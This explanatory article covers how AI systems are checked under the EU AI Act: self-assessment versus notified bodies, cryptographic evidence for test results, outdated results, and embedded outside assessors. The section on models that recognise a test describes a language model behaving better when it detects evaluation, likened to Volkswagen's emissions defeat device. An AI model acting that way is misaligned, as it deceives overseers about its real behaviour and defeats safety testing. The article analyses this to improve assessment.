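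For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026.

### Who carries out the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* and the amended text set out different conformity assessment procedures for different AI systems. Some involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
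|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as CV screening | The provider alone |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a provider that assesses its own AI system must verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and verify that the way it develops and monitors the AI system matches that documentation. So for a CV-screening tool, the first party to accept a passing scan would be the company that ran it, though a market surveillance authority might examine the same scan years later and disagree with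 the result.

Providers of biometric systems have a practical reason to want more standards. If the high-risk duties applied today, they would need a notified body, because the only cited standard deals with quality management. Similarly, manufacturers whose product law lets them avoid an outside assessment by following standards can do so only if standards or common specifications also cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

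The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to other Annex III uses, and in doing so it must consider how well self-assessment works. If authorities keep finding faults in systems that passed every check in a scan, providers could lose the right to assess themselves.

A scan can support any of these assessments, but it can't replace one. Suppose a cited standard required hiring tools to reach a minimum accuracy on a specified test. A pass would be good evidence that a tool met that requirement, but not that it met the rest of the standard. Without the standard, the same pass would show only that the tool reached a threshold somebody had chosen.

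ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has tried to bring scanning and assessment closer together with TS 104 008 (2026), a framework for conformity assessment based on continuous auditing. The idea is to keep collecting evidence and updating the verdict while a system is in use, which suits AI systems that change often. But Paul and Nandy point out that TS 104 008 is not a harmonised standard and doesn't define which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment. A company that follows it may have more recent evidence than its competitors, but gets no presumption of conformity.

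### Signed logs, secure hardware and proofs

A provider that scans its own system chooses the rules, the data and the timing. It could run a test twenty times and report only the best result, or test one model and sell another. An outsider who sees only "pass" can't rule this out, although cryptography can remove some of the doubt.

The simplest tool is a digital signature on the log. It shows that somebody with the company's private key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true.

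Cilla Ugarte and colleagues record SHA-256 file hashes as digital fingerprints of the training data and the finished model. If an auditor later receives a model file with the same hash, it is almost certainly the one the provider recorded, because changing even a single weight would change the hash.

Hashes are less useful against missing records. The team's software saves its evidence in a folder on the computer that runs the training, so a developer could delete the folder for a failed run. One remedy is to include the previous record's hash in each new record, so that a deletion breaks the chain. The provider could still rebuild the whole chain undetected, unless it regularly sent the latest hash to an outsider.

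Signatures and hashes don't show that the test ran on the recorded files. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can provide evidence that it did. The chip hashes the program it is about to run and signs that hash with a key protected inside the hardware. The program can add the score and the hashes of the model and test data. Someone in another country can then check the signature to confirm which test produced the result, a process called remote attestation.

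*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) applies this to model test suites. Its design protects the provider's model and the auditor's test questions even if the two sides don't trust each other. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for a provider to train its model on them.

The evidence depends on the security of the chip, because an attacker who extracted its key could sign false reports. The evidence covers only the model that ran inside the protected environment. To show that customers get the same model, the provider would also need attestation from the deployed product.

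A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to one specific model without disclosing that model. The provider can then prove that the committed model answered at least 850 of 1,000 published test questions correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or trusting a chip manufacturer.

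Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for large models. In *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Scaramuzza and colleagues (2025) found that most research dealt with proving how a model produced its outputs, and much less with data preparation and training, where many of the duties in Article 10 apply. Marino and Lane describe verifying claims without direct access as an open problem, and cite both papers as attempts to solve it.

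Cryptography doesn't stop a provider from choosing a convenient day, but random inspections can. Suppose a company switches its monitoring off on 30% of days. A scan on a day it chooses will always pass. Six scans on random days have a good chance of catching it:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

None of these methods shows that the rule was the right one. The gender ratio of 0.818 in the credit-scoring run probably compared two groups of men. A zero-knowledge proof could have proved that 0.818 is greater than 0.80, but the check would still have been useless as evidence about women.

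### When a result goes out of date

Even an honestly obtained result describes the system only as it was during the test. Marino and Lane argue that many AI systems will probably have changed by the time a human assessor finishes, and that slow checking software can have the same problem. If a provider updates its system every Monday and the checks take two days, the results describe the current version for only five days a week.

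A system's legal assessment can remain valid after its test results go out of date. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but the rebuilds that more than doubled a chatbot's error rate didn't clearly qualify as substantial. The article also exempts changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment. Such a system could go years without a new assessment, even if its original test scores no longer described its performance.

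Paul and Nandy's pipeline responds to changes that may fall short of a substantial modification. It checks for five warning signs, including a shift in the AI system's outputs over 24 hours and changes to that system's standing instructions. The mildest signs trigger new robustness tests within four hours. More serious ones also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours, and a newly discovered ability triggers a full reassessment.

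A compliance report could include similar information with every pass, listing an expiry date and the hashes of the model, instructions and documents that the provider tested. If any hash changed or the date passed, the result would become "unknown" until somebody reran the check. Some systems marked "unknown" would still pass, but rerunning an automatic check usually takes little effort.

### Models that recognise a test

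Scanning a computer doesn't change its minimum password length, but an AI model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

A passing result doesn't prove that a system behaves the same way outside the test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. Engineers had written that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it.

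This would make test results hard to interpret. For example, a provider might compare two versions of a model in a test where attacking somebody else's software would help the model finish its task. The newer version might attack less often, but also say more often that it is being tested.

The attack rate could be lower because the model behaves better, because it is better at recognising tests, or both. Asking the model whether an attack would be harmful wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it could answer correctly and still attack.

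Recognising tests could change the measured rate a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but only 1% of cases it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate would be:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

A provider with a limit of 3% would record a pass, although the model misbehaved more than three times as often in use.

Checking a sample of real use would help, because real sessions should contain fewer signs of a test that the model could detect. But serious misbehaviour may be too rare to find this way. If it happened once in 10,000 sessions, reviewers would need to examine about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

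A tester might also switch off a model's safeguards to find out what the model might do. This is reasonable, but the results don't directly apply to a product with its safeguards on. A rule for such a test should therefore record the configuration as well as the model's name.

### A compliant company that attackers breached

An organisation can meet a security standard and still be insecure. The US retailer Target was certified in September 2013 as meeting the payment card industry's security standard. Within about three months, attackers had stolen the details of some 40 million payment cards from its systems.

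*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (US Senate Commerce Committee staff, 2014) describes how attackers apparently got into Target's network with login details stolen from a small heating and air-conditioning contractor, then moved from less sensitive parts of the network to the systems that held card data. Target would have passed a check for whether it had installed security software that detects such attacks, but the company appears not to have acted on several warnings the software issued.

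When a certified company is breached, either the standard missed something important or the company had stopped meeting it, and the certificate would look the same in both cases. Visa said in 2009, after a breach at the payment processor Heartland, that investigators had never found a compromised company to be compliant at the time of its breach. Even if that is true, people relying on a certificate can't tell from it whether the company still complies.

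Target's breach shows why a compliance score shouldn't be the only measure of safety, but it doesn't show that the standard was useless, because the attacks the standard prevented are hard to count. A company that passes its AI Act checks should still investigate complaints and attack its own systems to look for problems the rules don't cover.

### Assessors inside the developers

People can notice problems that no rule covers and question whether the existing rules make sense. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside assessors more access to do this. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

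| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

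Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

These arrangements take some choices away from the developer. An assessor with an employee's access can look for failed tests that the company left out of its report, or ask an engineer why a threshold changed. An assessor limited to an agreed scope may miss a serious problem just outside it.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's staff have access because Anthropic agreed to give it. Even when there is no veto, redactions can leave readers with little to check, so they have to trust the assessor's judgement, much as they would have to trust a company's scan.

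The work is also hard to scale. Six people may be enough to learn a lot about one developer, but the AI Act will apply to far more providers than a few specialist organisations could examine. Software could do the repetitive part. An assessor might choose the rules and the test date, keep the test questions secret, and let the software run the checks and sign the results. This would give the assessor more time for questions such as whether anyone acts on the warnings.

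An embedded assessor's report has no special status under the AI Act either. It gives no presumption of conformity and can't replace a notified body's assessment where the Act requires one. A provider or an authority could use it as evidence, as they could a passing scan, but would still have to decide how much to rely on it.
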